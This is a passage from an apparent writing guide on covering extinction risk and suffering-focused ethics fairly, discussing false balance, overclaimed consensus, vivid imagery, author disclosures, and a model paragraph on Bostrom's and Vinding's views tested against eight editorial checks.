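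Moral claims are harder to check, because no experiment can show how much happiness makes up for an hour of torture. The number of philosophers on each side is some evidence of which arguments have survived criticism, but it also reflects who gets jobs and funding. A writer can present both views as serious without suggesting that philosophers are evenly divided.

Another kind of false balance presents compatible claims as opposing sides. "Survival would probably be good" and "survival could lead to vast suffering" can both be true. If a radio producer invites one guest to defend each, listeners will hear a debate between people who haven't contradicted each other. Pairing a moderate with an extremist is just as misleading. Listeners who hear a cautious longtermist debate someone who would welcome extinction learn very little about people who merely give suffering extra weight.

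The opposite mistake is to claim a consensus that doesn't exist. Knutsson cites a 2017 paper in *Health Security* that says most in-depth philosophical work has rejected giving future generations less inherent value. That may be true of people who will certainly exist. But to count all the lives lost through extinction, the paper also has to assume that bringing extra people into existence is valuable, and it doesn't follow that most philosophers think so. Knutsson complains that the paper mentions none of the philosophers who disagree.

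### Vivid suffering and personal stakes

Bland language can mislead too. A reader who sees only "disvalue" and "negative welfare" will find it hard to understand why anyone would refuse to trade torture for happiness. A passage about that refusal needs a sentence or two on what torture does to a person, but the same description adds nothing to an argument about how to govern space settlement.

A writer who describes conditions on a chicken farm is reporting facts that others can check, while one who describes the suffering of digital prisoners in the year 5000 is inventing the details. Each invented detail makes the scenario less probable, since more things have to be true at once, but it may well make readers believe in it more. The writer can reduce this effect by stating the uncertainty in the same sentence as the description.

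Pleasant scenes need the same care. Solovyev's twinkling galaxy probably affects readers much as the "utopia" version affected participants in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. A text that describes paradise vividly and dystopia abstractly, or the reverse, is lopsided even if both get equal space.

An author may have a financial or moral stake in the subject, or both. Scientific American printed Solovyev's position at the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, and he says in the piece that he helps coordinate its search for signals from other civilisations. He also mentions Starshot, a related project to send small probes to the stars. Readers can therefore see that he has professional reasons to find interstellar travel exciting. Knutsson also discloses that he worked at the Foundational Research Institute and left its website after the dispute over the guidelines.

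Readers need to know about an author's moral convictions when the argument depends on them, even though such convictions are not conflicts of interest. A disclosure could be as short as this: "I work for a charity that funds research on extinction. I also think that creating happy people makes the world better, and my argument depends on that." It should also mention any agreement about what the author may write, and appear with the text rather than in a later annual report. Organisations can use labels for a similar purpose. After the criticism, CEA's editor promised to state on the handbook's title page that it was CEA's project, and in the introduction that others would have chosen different essays. A disclosure doesn't make a one-sided passage fair, and critics still have to answer the argument after reading the disclosure.

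### A model paragraph and eight checks

The paragraph below is for a general magazine article on whether preventing extinction should come first.

> Preventing human extinction would save billions of lives and keep a good future possible, but it would not guarantee one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people acting for everyone's good should put avoiding extinction and other permanent catastrophes first. His argument depends on a moral premise, that enough happiness can make up for other people's suffering, and a forecast, that the future will contain more happiness than suffering. Others, such as the writer Magnus Vinding, think happiness cannot readily make up for extreme suffering. They can share Bostrom's forecast and still worry more about a small chance of vast suffering, which might arise if a future economy exploited conscious software as we exploit farmed animals. Nobody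 yet knows whether software can suffer. Critics object that Vinding's view could imply that a world with billions of happy people is worse than no world because a few others are in agony. A pessimistic forecast would not justify harming anyone.

An editor can put eight questions to a passage like this. Any "no" means that it needs more work.

1. Does the author present survival as making a good future possible, without promising one?
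2. Does the author attribute each view to people who hold it?
3. Can a reader tell the moral claims from the forecasts?
4. Wherever the author calls one outcome better or worse than another, are the values behind the ranking clear?
5. Does each reply answer a premise that the opposing view needs?
6. Do the verbs and the vivid details match the evidence?
7. Would a careless reader still see that the text gives no excuse for violence?
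8. Has someone who holds each view read the passage?

The opening sentence passes the first check but fails the second, because "critics" could be anyone. "Utilitarians who weigh happiness and suffering equally" would identify them, though it is six words longer.

The paragraph passes the third check only because it doesn't forecast that future lives will be "good on average". Vinding could not share that forecast without also accepting a view about how much suffering counts. The paragraph passes the fourth check because it states the values behind the comparison with "no world" before making the comparison. It passes the fifth because Vinding's claim directly contradicts Bostrom's moral premise, and the utilitarians object to Vinding's values, not to a forecast he may not hold.

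"Might arise" is about right for digital minds, and the next sentence gives the main uncertainty, so the answer to the sixth check is yes. The last sentence addresses the seventh check. Without it, readers who had just met the idea that an empty world could be better than ours would have to work out for themselves that it doesn't justify any action.

The answer to the eighth question is no, because nobody who shares Bostrom's view or Vinding's has read the paragraph. An editor should send it to one person from each side before printing it.
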